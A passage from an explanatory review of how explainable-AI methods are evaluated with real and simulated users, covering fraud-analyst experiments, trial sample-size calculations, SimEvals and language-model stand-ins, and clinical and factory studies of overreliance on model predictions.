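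Results like these may mean that the explanation is bad or that the task left it little room to help, as Jessica Hullman discusses in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* A perfect reasoner could get everything in a list of important features from the order details and the model's prediction, so the list can help real people only by leading them to use that information better. If the details of a borderline order don't reveal whether it is fraudulent, no list of features will improve the decision. That is a real possibility here, because the retailer's system has already removed the easy cases. Hullman recommends checking how much the available information could improve decisions before testing an explanation on people. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) partly does this, using programs in place of the analysts, and its results broadly agree with the experiment's.

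In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions, so that they could learn when to trust those features. They also wanted the interface to use the explanations to direct them to the relevant parts of an order, which would save time instead of giving them more to read. Both requests are more about reviewing orders than about how the model works.

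Some evidence supports giving people this kind of help. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a related test that used a proxy task for matching submitted papers to suitable reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made participants confident but led to worse decisions. Highlighting the passages the two documents shared, without explaining any model, led to better decisions than those methods or the model's score alone.

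### What could have changed the result

Neither experiment showed that explanations improve decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they call their conclusions dramatically different from those of 2021, a difference they attribute to their more realistic design. They write that Jesus and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but the 2021 paper reported no significant difference between any explanation method and the score alone. The clearest reversal was in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by almost six in 2022.

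Still, the explanations appeared to help in 2021 and did not in 2022, and it is worth asking which changes could be responsible.

The fraud rate affects accuracy even if analysts behave in exactly the same way. If *r* is the share of orders that are fraudulent, then

$$\text{accuracy}=r\times(\text{share of fraud caught})+(1-r)\times(\text{share of legitimate orders approved})$$

Applying this to the 2021 results with *r* = 0.15 instead of 0.5 gives 77.0% for order details only, 72.1% for the score and 78.1% to 80.5% for the three explanation methods. Working without the model goes from the best condition to worse than any with explanations. But the apparent benefit of explanations over the score alone remains after reweighting, at six to eight points. Explanations also have lower regret than the score alone, at 11.5% to 12.4% against 13.8%, when calculated from the same figures and assuming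 all orders have equal value.

The change of measure can't be the reason either, because Amarasinghe and colleagues reported accuracy as well as regret, and explanations made almost no difference to accuracy in their experiment. The new measure does matter for a different finding, because the score would have looked like a clear improvement in decisions if they had measured only accuracy.

The option to escalate probably had a small direct effect. Analysts escalated 2.2% of orders with the score and at most 3.2% with an explanation, so counting escalations as correct could shift the comparison by only about one percentage point.

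A more likely possibility is that the fraud rate changed the analysts' behaviour. People who expect fraud in about one order in seven may apply the wrong standard to a sample where half the orders are fraudulent. Radiology researchers face the same problem when they test doctors on an unusually high proportion of cancers. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the researchers tried to reduce this effect by telling the people reading the scans in advance that half the cases were malignant. Jesus and colleagues do not report telling the analysts the fraud rate.

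Chance could also explain much of the apparent improvement. The score-only result in 2021 comes from 200 decisions, so its margin of error is about seven points either way. On the orders that all three analysts reviewed in that stage, they agreed no more than chance would predict. If that stage happened to go badly, any stage that followed would have looked better by comparison.

In both experiments, all three analysts also went through the stages in the same order, from order details to score to explanations. The later conditions could therefore look better because the analysts had gained experience, or worse because they were tired. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that their analysts saw SHAP explanations first and the fake ones last, by which time they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. By 2022 the analysts had also already reviewed 900 orders with explanations in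 the earlier experiment.

The researchers changed the fraud rate, the available choices, the measure and the number of orders at once, so we can't separate the effects of behaviour, chance and practice by comparing the two experiments. Separating them would require a study in which the same analysts reviewed both balanced and natural samples, in random order. The 2022 design is clearly the better guide to what would happen at this retailer, but its results don't prove that the unrealistic features of the 2021 design produced a false benefit.

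The experiment also does not rule out a modest real benefit. With 500 orders in each condition, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of almost five percentage points. Even if every decision were independent, an experiment of this size would detect a true rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% only about 55% of the time.

### Three analysts

With only three analysts, one with odd habits could drive the result, and there is no way to tell whether a fourth would have behaved similarly. Amarasinghe and colleagues say they used "all the analysts available" for this work at the retailer. They also randomly assigned orders, not people, to conditions, so each analyst worked under every condition. When they adjusted for differences between analysts and in order value, the effects on speed barely changed.

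This is a good reply if the question is whether this retailer should show these explanations to its analysts, because those three people are the whole population of interest. It doesn't support claims about fraud analysts in general, let alone about the usefulness of explanations. The adjustment can correct for one analyst being slower than the others, but it can't show how someone else would respond to the explanations.

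Radiology studies also tend to involve a few experts, called readers, who each judge many cases, and radiologists have a convention for this situation. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, if researchers want to generalise to other readers. With fewer than four, they advise an analysis whose conclusions apply to new cases but only to the readers in the study. They consider such a study a useful first step, and the fraud experiment fits that description well.

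Larger groups are hard to find. Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the 2022 experiment, recall that the analysts had to take time from their regular work to participate. Most companies don't have dozens of people doing the same specialised job, and those that do may not want them to spend time on an experiment.

### How many analysts a trial would need

A trial that could support general claims would randomly assign each analyst to work either with or without explanations, recruiting from several companies if necessary. If everyone worked under every condition instead, an analyst might learn from the explanations and apply the lesson to orders without them.

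Suppose that analysts are right 80% of the time with the score alone, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 85%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of independent decisions in each group:

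$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two accuracy rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values for the chosen error risks. With accuracy rates of 0.80 and 0.85, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 902 decisions per group.

Two analysts making 500 decisions each would seem to be enough. But decisions by the same person are not independent, because some analysts are better than others. If the two people with explanations happen to be the better ones, the explanations will get the credit. The intracluster correlation, written ρ, measures how alike one person's decisions are compared with decisions by different people. With *m* decisions per analyst, the number of decisions needed increases by a factor called the design effect:

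$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

If ρ is 0.02 and each analyst makes 500 decisions, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98. Each group then needs about 9,900 decisions, so it needs 20 analysts, and the whole trial needs 40.

The required number of analysts depends almost entirely on the correlation between decisions made by the same analyst. At an average accuracy of 80%, a correlation of just 0.02 means that analysts' true accuracy rates have a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, which is larger than the five-point effect the trial is designed to detect. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* also warns that even a low correlation can matter a great deal when each cluster (here, one analyst's decisions) is large.

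| Correlation, ρ | Spread in analysts' accuracy (standard deviation) | Design effect | Decisions per group | Analysts per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 1.00 | 902 | 2 |
| 0.005 | 2.8 points | 3.50 | 3,200 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 4.0 points | 5.99 | 5,400 | 11 |
| 0.02 | 5.7 points | 10.98 | 9,900 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 8.9 points | 25.95 | 23,400 | 47 |
| 0.10 | 12.6 points | 50.90 | 45,900 | 92 |

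Naqvi and colleagues put typical correlations at 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites. Nobody has published a figure for the fraud analysts in either of these experiments, and three people would be too few to estimate one reliably. A company could estimate it beforehand from its records if it knows which past decisions were wrong.

Asking each analyst to review more orders hardly reduces the number of analysts needed. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) show in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* that the number of clusters in each group must exceed *n*ρ, however large the clusters are. Here *n*ρ is 902 × 0.02, or just over 18. Raising the workload from 500 orders to 2,000 would reduce the requirement only from 20 analysts per group to 19. Cutting it to 100 orders would raise the requirement to 27 but reduce the total number of decisions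 by almost three-quarters, so it may be the better choice if analysts' time is expensive.

Forty professionals is an ambitious but feasible sample. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested 32 intelligence analysts and cites studies with 29 journalists and 48 factory workers, the latter being one of the larger workplace trials of explanations. But if the correlation were 0.05, the fraud trial would need 94 people.

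In the intelligence analysts' study, everyone worked under both conditions, and the researchers balanced the order. This design largely cancels out differences in skill between analysts, leaving the variation in how much the explanations affect each person. A fraud trial with the same design could use far fewer people, provided that what analysts learned from the explanations didn't carry over to the orders they reviewed without explanations.

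These calculations assume the trial measures accuracy. A trial judged by percent dollar regret would probably need to be larger, because order values vary and missing one large fraud can outweigh dozens of smaller mistakes.

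## Machine-learning agents as stand-ins for human users

A trial with 40 fraud analysts would be hard to arrange for one explanation method, let alone for a dozen. Rong and colleagues suggest simulated users as a cheaper way to evaluate explanations, and give data debugging as an example. The best-developed version is SimEvals. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose that researchers use it to try many kinds of explanation on a program first, then test only the promising ones on people.

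The simulated users in the LIME and CAIPI experiments followed rules that the researchers had written and had a list of the bad words from the start. A SimEvals agent is a machine-learning model that starts with neither rules nor a list. It learns from examples to answer the question that study participants would face.

### From screen to score

SimEvals has three steps, which work as follows for the missing-values bug from the study of data scientists, where the researchers had replaced some high earners' ages with the average age.

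1. The researchers draw many smaller datasets from the census data, plant the bug in about half of them and train an income model on each. For each model, they record what a participant would see, which is a set of people from the data with the model's predictions and the explanations. They label the record "bug" or "no bug".
2. They train the agent, a neural network, to predict the label from the record. This corresponds to the practice questions in a human study.
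3. They test the agent on new records. Its accuracy is the score for that kind of explanation.

A separate agent receives each kind of explanation, and another agent receives only the predictions. The difference between an explanation agent's score and the prediction-only agent's score estimates how much usable information that kind of explanation adds.

A simple bound shows what such a score can prove. Let *Z* be everything on the participant's screen and *u* the right answer. Nobody who relies on *Z* alone can be right more often, on average, than

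$$A^*(Z)=\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_u \Pr(u\mid Z)\Big]$$

which is the accuracy of always picking the likelier answer. If a spike in the age chart means a bug nine times out of ten, and a smooth chart means no bug nine times out of ten, the limit is 90%. An agent can't beat this limit except by luck, so a high score proves that the information is there. A low score is weaker evidence, because the agent may have failed to learn how to use the information.

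### Agents and crowd workers on the same questions

Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. For the first, forward simulation, they took the human results from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two, they recruited 80 crowd workers per task, 20 for each kind of explanation. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. In the second task, workers saw a furniture item's height, length and predicted price, and said whether making it longer would raise the price. In the third, workers looked for the missing-values bug.

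| Task | What was shown | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| | Anchors (if-then rules) | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Would more length raise the price? | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Is there a missing-values bug? | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
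| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

The best evidence for simulation is that it showed which explanation suits which task. For both agents and people, LIME worked far better than the other explanations on the furniture questions but much worse than SHAP and GAM on the missing-values bug. LIME's weights approximate the model near one item, so they indicate which way the price would move if the item's length changed. A SHAP score measures how much the item's present length contributes to its price, and can be positive even when more length would lower the price.

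The agents also helped with the design of the human study. With SHAP scores for one person in the census data, the agent detected the bug 63.2% of the time, compared with 84% for ten people and 99.8% for 100. Chen and colleagues therefore gave participants charts that combined the scores of 1,000 people.

Still, the crowd workers did much worse than the agents. People who saw only predictions were right 40.7% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. This low baseline makes SHAP look more helpful than it was, because SHAP's lead is almost 27 points over predictions alone but only about 17 points over a coin toss.

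After 16 training examples, about as many as people practised on, the LIME agent already scored 94.5% on the furniture questions, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap. Results also varied more among people who used LIME (a standard deviation of 28 points) than among those without explanations (13 points). Chen and colleagues believe that many of the LIME users worked out how to use its scores and others never did.

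Chen and colleagues got those results after making the task easier. In pilot studies, people struggled with three or more features, so the final version had two. An early version of the instructions defined the importance scores in detail, but many participants wrongly took a positive score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more. They replaced the definition with a vaguer one so that people would learn from the feedback. A simulation could not have revealed this problem, because an agent never reads the instructions.

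### Ranking explanations and predicting how much they help

An agent can be wrong about every score and still put the explanations in the right order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition under which this is certain to happen. Let μ<sub>i</sub> be people's average result with explanation *i*, and let the stand-in's average be μ<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>, where ε<sub>i</sub> is its error. The stand-in ranks two explanations correctly if

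$$|\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

The agent's errors must vary less from one explanation to another than people's results do. An error that is the same for every explanation cancels out when the explanations are compared, however large it is.

In Chen and colleagues' results, the agent and people did better under the same condition on one task but not on another. On the missing-values bug, the agent's accuracy was 32.6 points higher than people's with SHAP and 26.6 points higher with predictions only. These errors differ by 6 points, less than the 26.7-point difference between people's results in the two conditions, so the agent and people still rank the conditions in the same order. On the furniture questions, the agent's accuracy was 23.5 points higher than people's with SHAP and 11.7 points higher without an explanation. These errors differ by 11.8 points, more than the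 7.2-point difference between people's results, so people did slightly worse with SHAP than without it, while the agent did slightly better. The difference between the two groups of people was not statistically significant, which supports Chen and colleagues' advice to ignore small differences between agents.

An agent can also rank explanations correctly but mispredict how much they will help people. LIME improved forward simulation by about 11 points for both the agent and people, although the human figures are too uncertain to show that the effects were really that close. On the furniture questions, it improved the agent's accuracy by 39 points and people's by 21. A company needs to know the size of the benefit to weigh it against drawbacks, such as the extra time the fraud analysts took with some explanations.

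### Simulated fraud analysts

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied SimEvals to the later fraud experiment. Their agents were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each agent learned from 1,000 orders and judged the 500 orders that the real analysts had seen with the same kind of explanation. The scores are percent dollar regret, so lower is better.

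| What was shown with the order | Fraud model alone | Simulated analysts | Real analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explanation gave the agents a statistically significant advantage over the score alone, which matches the result for the analysts. Martin and colleagues argue that running the simulation first could have led the researchers to look for better explanations before using up the analysts' time.

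This is weaker support than a correct positive prediction would be. The 90% confidence interval for the agent that saw only the score runs from 4.7% to 12.7%, so the test could have missed a useful benefit. Martin and colleagues also note that both agents and analysts did better with TreeInterpreter and SHAP than with LIME. But each condition used different orders, and those shown with LIME may have been harder. The fraud model alone, which used no explanations, did best and worst on the same sets of orders as the agents.

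Martin and colleagues then checked whether the agents' outputs predicted what the analysts decided about each order. They measured this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a program gives a higher score to an order that an analyst judged fraudulent than to one that was not. Guessing gives 0.5. The agents scored 0.727 with TreeInterpreter, 0.675 with LIME and 0.731 with SHAP. The fraud model's own score did about as well, at 0.734, 0.695 and 0.703, so the agents gave the retailer no information about the analysts' individual decisions beyond what it already had from its model.

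The researchers also used the agents to try a design that left out the order details. An agent that saw only the score and the TreeInterpreter explanation did almost as well as before, with a regret of 7.2% instead of 7.1%. With LIME, regret rose from 10.3% to 15.2%. Martin and colleagues suggest that hiding most of the order could save analysts time with TreeInterpreter. However, the analysts said in interviews that nearly all the details matter somewhat when an order is legitimate, and nobody has tested the shorter screen on them.

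### What a high or low score implies

If a good agent gains nothing from an explanation, people probably won't either. Chen and colleagues found another example in the 2020 dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, where one bug was wrong training labels. Agents detected it more than 95% of the time from the model's predictions, but only 50% to 65% from heatmaps. The people in the original study had also relied on the predictions.

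People may still succeed where an agent fails if they have information it lacks. A fraud analyst might recognise a delivery address from an earlier scam, whereas the agents had learned from only 1,000 orders. Such outside knowledge adds to *Z* and can raise the bound.

Researchers may also choose a poor agent. The network that Chen and colleagues used for the missing-values bug processes each person's record separately and adds up the results. Given SHAP scores for 100 people, it was right 99.8% of the time. A version that joined the results end to end was right 57.9% of the time, and needed 4.5 times as much training data to reach 99.5%. A team that tried only this version might have rejected SHAP, which was one of the two best explanations for human users.

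An agent can score well by using information that people may not notice. For example, Cardozo and colleagues' classifier could identify faulty networks from heatmaps in which the researchers saw nothing useful. An agent can also do well with a misleading explanation. If every importance score had the wrong sign, an agent would learn to reverse the signs, while most people would presumably believe them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend separate checks that an explanation is faithful and simple enough to read.

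### When participants answer the wrong question

Researchers choose the question an agent answers, and that question may be a poor substitute for the real decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this with people in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants saw pictures of meals with advice from a supposed AI system, designed to be right 75% of the time. The explanation was four similar plates for half of the meals, and a list of the ingredients the system had supposedly recognised for the other half.

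In the first experiment, 183 crowd workers did a proxy task, predicting whether the system would call a meal high in fat. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar plates or listed ingredients, but 62% would have preferred the system that showed similar plates. In the second experiment, 102 others decided for themselves whether the meal was high in fat. Of those who saw explanations, 63% preferred the system that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more.

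Yet the ingredient lists were worse at helping people catch the system's mistakes. When the system was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% with the similar plates. The proxy task had shown no such difference, so even a perfect simulation of it would have missed the result that matters most for finding faults. Participants' preferences in the second experiment would also have been misleading, because they favored the ingredient lists.

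Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People had to study the system's explanation to predict its answer, but they could skim or ignore the explanation when judging a meal. In a small follow-up study, eleven people made the real decision while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task, which fits this account. Even the second experiment was only moderately realistic, since nobody's work or diet depended on the answers.

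### Language models as study participants

Large language models can read the same instructions as people and draw on general knowledge, so they may be closer substitutes for human users than agents trained on one task. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, had seven models repeat a study of two kinds of explanation. The best models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. They did well on prediction tasks but poorly when asked to rate their own confidence. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to compare concept-based explanations on a larger scale than would be practical with people, to help decide which human studies are worth funding.

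*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that results from language models may not carry over to people. Hong and Roth showed people and language models a question and another model's answer, then asked how that model would answer a related yes-or-no question. Adding the model's explanation of its reasoning raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. Among 28 people, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

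Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. In one typical condition, the explanation led the weaker model to answer 77.2% of the questions instead of 44.2%, and its accuracy rose from 35.8% to 65.9%. If it had guessed at random whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from 63.7% to 77.3%, a gain of about 14 points instead of 30. On questions of the same type, people's accuracy fell by two points. The language model's answers also matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

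Broader studies of human behaviour show a similar pattern. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites research in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 experiments, and other comparisons in which they overestimated effect sizes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that the models don't react as people do to small changes in wording that alter the meaning. That could matter for explanations, because in the furniture pilots the wording of the instructions changed how people read the importance scores.

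In the broadest test so far, Kenny and colleagues had 14 language models take the place of participants in adapted versions of five explanation studies. They measured how well each model's ranking of the explanations matched people's, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.65, and every model had a positive average across the five studies. The models also reproduced larger differences between groups of people more easily, as the condition for correct rankings would suggest.

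One of the five studies was about debugging. In the original, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a diabetes model by changing its training data. They did best with a dashboard that explained both the data and the model, next best with one that explained only the data, and worst with one that explained only the model. Six language models reproduced this order exactly, and six got one neighbouring pair the wrong way round. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored −0.5. The average score was 0.57, but a random ordering of three dashboards would score above zero half the time. Only five models scored reliably above zero.

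Kenny and colleagues point out that the differences between the human groups were small. The test of success was also coarse, since it used only 116 patient records. In the sample of the language models' attempts they examined, 40 set a new best accuracy, 19 of them by classifying exactly one more patient correctly.

Newer and larger models were not consistently better stand-ins. GPT-5 mini had the highest average match with people, at 0.88, compared with 0.71 for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Greater ability can even make a model less useful for testing explanations. When asked to identify people's professions from short biographies, the language models did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers, so Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main results.

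## Clinicians and factory workers deciding whether to trust a prediction

People who use a model at work rarely see its training data and usually can't change the model. They encounter a bug as a single wrong prediction. Suppose a model has learned to associate weak bones with pneumonia and reports a high risk of pneumonia for an elderly patient who actually has heart failure. A developer could find the fault by comparing hundreds of cases, but the doctor is judging one prediction for one patient, and most of the model's earlier predictions were probably right.

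To benefit from an explanation, the clinician has to doubt the prediction enough to read the explanation carefully, and then recognise that what it highlights has nothing to do with pneumonia. But she may not need the explanation if she already doubts the prediction, and she has little reason to study it if the prediction looks plausible.

Overreliance means following a model's output when it is wrong. The opposite mistake is underreliance, which means rejecting the output when it is right. For yes-or-no decisions, both affect a person's accuracy as follows:

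$$\text{accuracy}=a\,f+(1-a)\,o$$

Here *a* is the share of the model's predictions that are right, *f* is the share of right predictions that the person follows, and *o* is the share of wrong predictions that the person overrules. An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the model raises *f* and lowers *o*. Since most models are right much more often than they are wrong, the person's accuracy can rise even as overreliance gets worse.

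Some studies can't show how explanations affect people's responses to wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice was correct, so anything that made participants agree more often would have improved their accuracy.

Overreliance matters more when the model has a bug, because a bug can concentrate errors in one group. A model might be right about 95% of all patients but wrong about nearly every patient over 80 with heart failure. For those patients, a correct decision depends almost entirely on the doctor overruling the model.

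### Clinicians with a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from this kind of bug in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, examination and laboratory results, and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

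Each clinician judged two cases unaided and six with a model's prediction. Three of the six predictions came from a sound model and three from a deliberately biased one. For 226 clinicians, the predictions came with image-based explanations of what the model had relied on. The other 231 saw only the predictions. Clinicians were 73.0% accurate unaided, and the table shows how accuracy changed with each kind of help.

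| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered accuracy by much more than the sound model raised it. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, about a fifth, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for this recovery runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful partial benefit is still possible. Explanations could not have fully restored accuracy, because accuracy with the biased model and explanations was 4.9 points below the unaided level at the favourable end of its own confidence interval.

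The explanations exposed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A simulated user with a list of irrelevant features would have rejected those predictions. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. This is also a problem for regulators, because the US Food and Drug Administration has called for AI models' logic to be transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

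Reading vignettes on a screen differs from treating patients on a hospital ward. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, which describes another study with artificial cases, points out that a clinician would normally examine the patient and notice visible signs of distress or changes in the skin. These signs might help a doctor catch a biased prediction. But doctors on a busy ward also have less time to read explanations, so it is hard to say whether the vignettes made the bias look more or less harmful than it would be in practice.

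### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results from two randomised experiments with people who inspect images for a living. All participants saw a model's score from 0 to 100, where anything below 90 suggested a problem. In each experiment, one of the two groups also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

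In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the second, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good items a person passes and the share of bad items they catch, so someone who passed everything would score 50%.

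| Result | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and radiologists' by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). They did not slow either group down. Of the factory workers with heatmaps, 73.1% scored higher than the model did alone (95.6%).

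The last row of the table is the most relevant to debugging, and the two experiments had opposite results there. Factory workers with heatmaps overruled more of the wrong predictions, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer. Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefit of heatmaps mainly to people following the model when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. The radiologists improved only at following the model when it was right.

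The model's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Putting the radiologists' results into the formula with *a* = 0.9 gives an ordinary accuracy of 70.9% without heatmaps and 79.0% with them. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed more of the model's correct predictions, which added 8.7 points, and overruled fewer of its wrong ones, which subtracted 0.7. If radiologists behaved the same way with patients about whom the model was always wrong, heatmaps would lower their accuracy from 57.7% to 50.8%.

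Five images are too few to show how radiologists generally treat wrong predictions, and the encouraging factory result also rests on too few cases to generalize. The experiments are good evidence that heatmaps can improve inspection when the model is accurate, but weak evidence about overreliance.

### Why heatmaps helped more in the factory

The most likely reason is that a worker can check a heatmap of a circuit board by eye. The heatmap marks a place where the board seems to differ from a faultless one, and the worker can look there for a missing component. If nothing is wrong, the worker can dismiss the alarm without knowing anything about the model. Jabbour's clinicians had a harder inference to make. A highlight on a patient's bones is evidence that the model is unreliable, and a clinician who understands this still has to decide without the model's help whether the patient has pneumonia.

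*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two older experiments and reports that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts. They did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they added hardly any useful information that people lacked. For a factory worker with a few seconds to inspect a crowded board, the location of a possible defect is useful information.

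Skill seems to matter less than one might expect. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with crowd workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the professionals. Heatmaps made neither the radiologists nor Jabbour's participants better at overruling the model, although the radiologists were specialists in reading X-rays and most of Jabbour's participants presumably were not.

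Time pressure could also have favoured heatmaps in the factory, since a heatmap that narrows the search should help more when there is no time to search the whole picture. The workers had at most 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per picture, while the radiologists had about 42 seconds. But on average the workers took only about five seconds per picture and the radiologists between ten and eleven, so neither group came close to its limit. Nobody varied the time limit, so we can only guess at its effect.

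The models also made different kinds of errors. The factory model made occasional mistakes, which Senoner and colleagues say are typically caused by things like dust and changes in lighting. Jabbour's biased model was systematically wrong, and it supplied half of the predictions each clinician saw. Senoner and colleagues suggest that this made clinicians trust all the predictions less, which could explain why explanations added only 1.5 points to accuracy even with the sound model. This is reasonable, but the results could also differ because heatmaps are useful for finding defects.

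### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Unlike both of these studies, a well-known test of SHAP explanations in medicine had no prediction-only baseline, and its results show why one is needed. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) describe Prescience, a system that predicts whether a patient's blood oxygen will fall dangerously low.

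Prescience shows the patient's risk compared with normal and breaks it down into factors that multiply together. In one example, a normal pulse multiplied the odds by 0.75, shallow breaths by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and everything else by 1.2, giving about 2.4 times the normal odds. An anaesthetist can't change the patient's weight during surgery but can change the size of the breaths.

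Five anaesthetists reviewed recordings of past operations and estimated the risk that the patient's oxygen would fall. For about half the cases they had only the patient's data, and for the rest they also had Prescience's risk score and its explanation. Lundberg and colleagues use the AUC, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing, to report how well the estimates separated cases in which oxygen fell from the others.

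| Prediction task | Anaesthetists alone | With score and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthetists clearly did better with Prescience, but they received the score and the explanation together. An anaesthetist who ignored the explanation and copied the score would have reached 0.83 on the first task. So the explanation might have helped, made no difference, or encouraged the anaesthetists to change a score they should have followed. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the anaesthetists adjusted Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

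Lundberg and colleagues also suggest that Prescience could help US doctors anticipate an extra 2.4 million episodes of low oxygen a year, assuming that doctors now anticipate 15% of episodes and would anticipate 30% with its help. Even if those figures are right, the benefit might come entirely from the risk score rather than the explanation. The explanation is also meant to help doctors choose a treatment, and it might do so, but the study didn't test this because the anaesthetists only estimated risks.

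Studies that add a model's prediction and its explanation in separate stages suggest that most of the improvement in people's accuracy comes from the prediction. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation comparing parts of the scan with scans from the training data. The prediction accounted for 85% of the improvement, and the further gain from the explanation was not statistically significant.

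*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Participants in both studies saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of these small gains.

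### Trust, confidence and reliance

Many projects aim to increase users' trust in a model, which is an improvement only if that trust is justified. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* distinguishes perceived trust from justified trust, and warns that persuasive but diffuse heatmaps can hide a model's failures and make clinicians overconfident.

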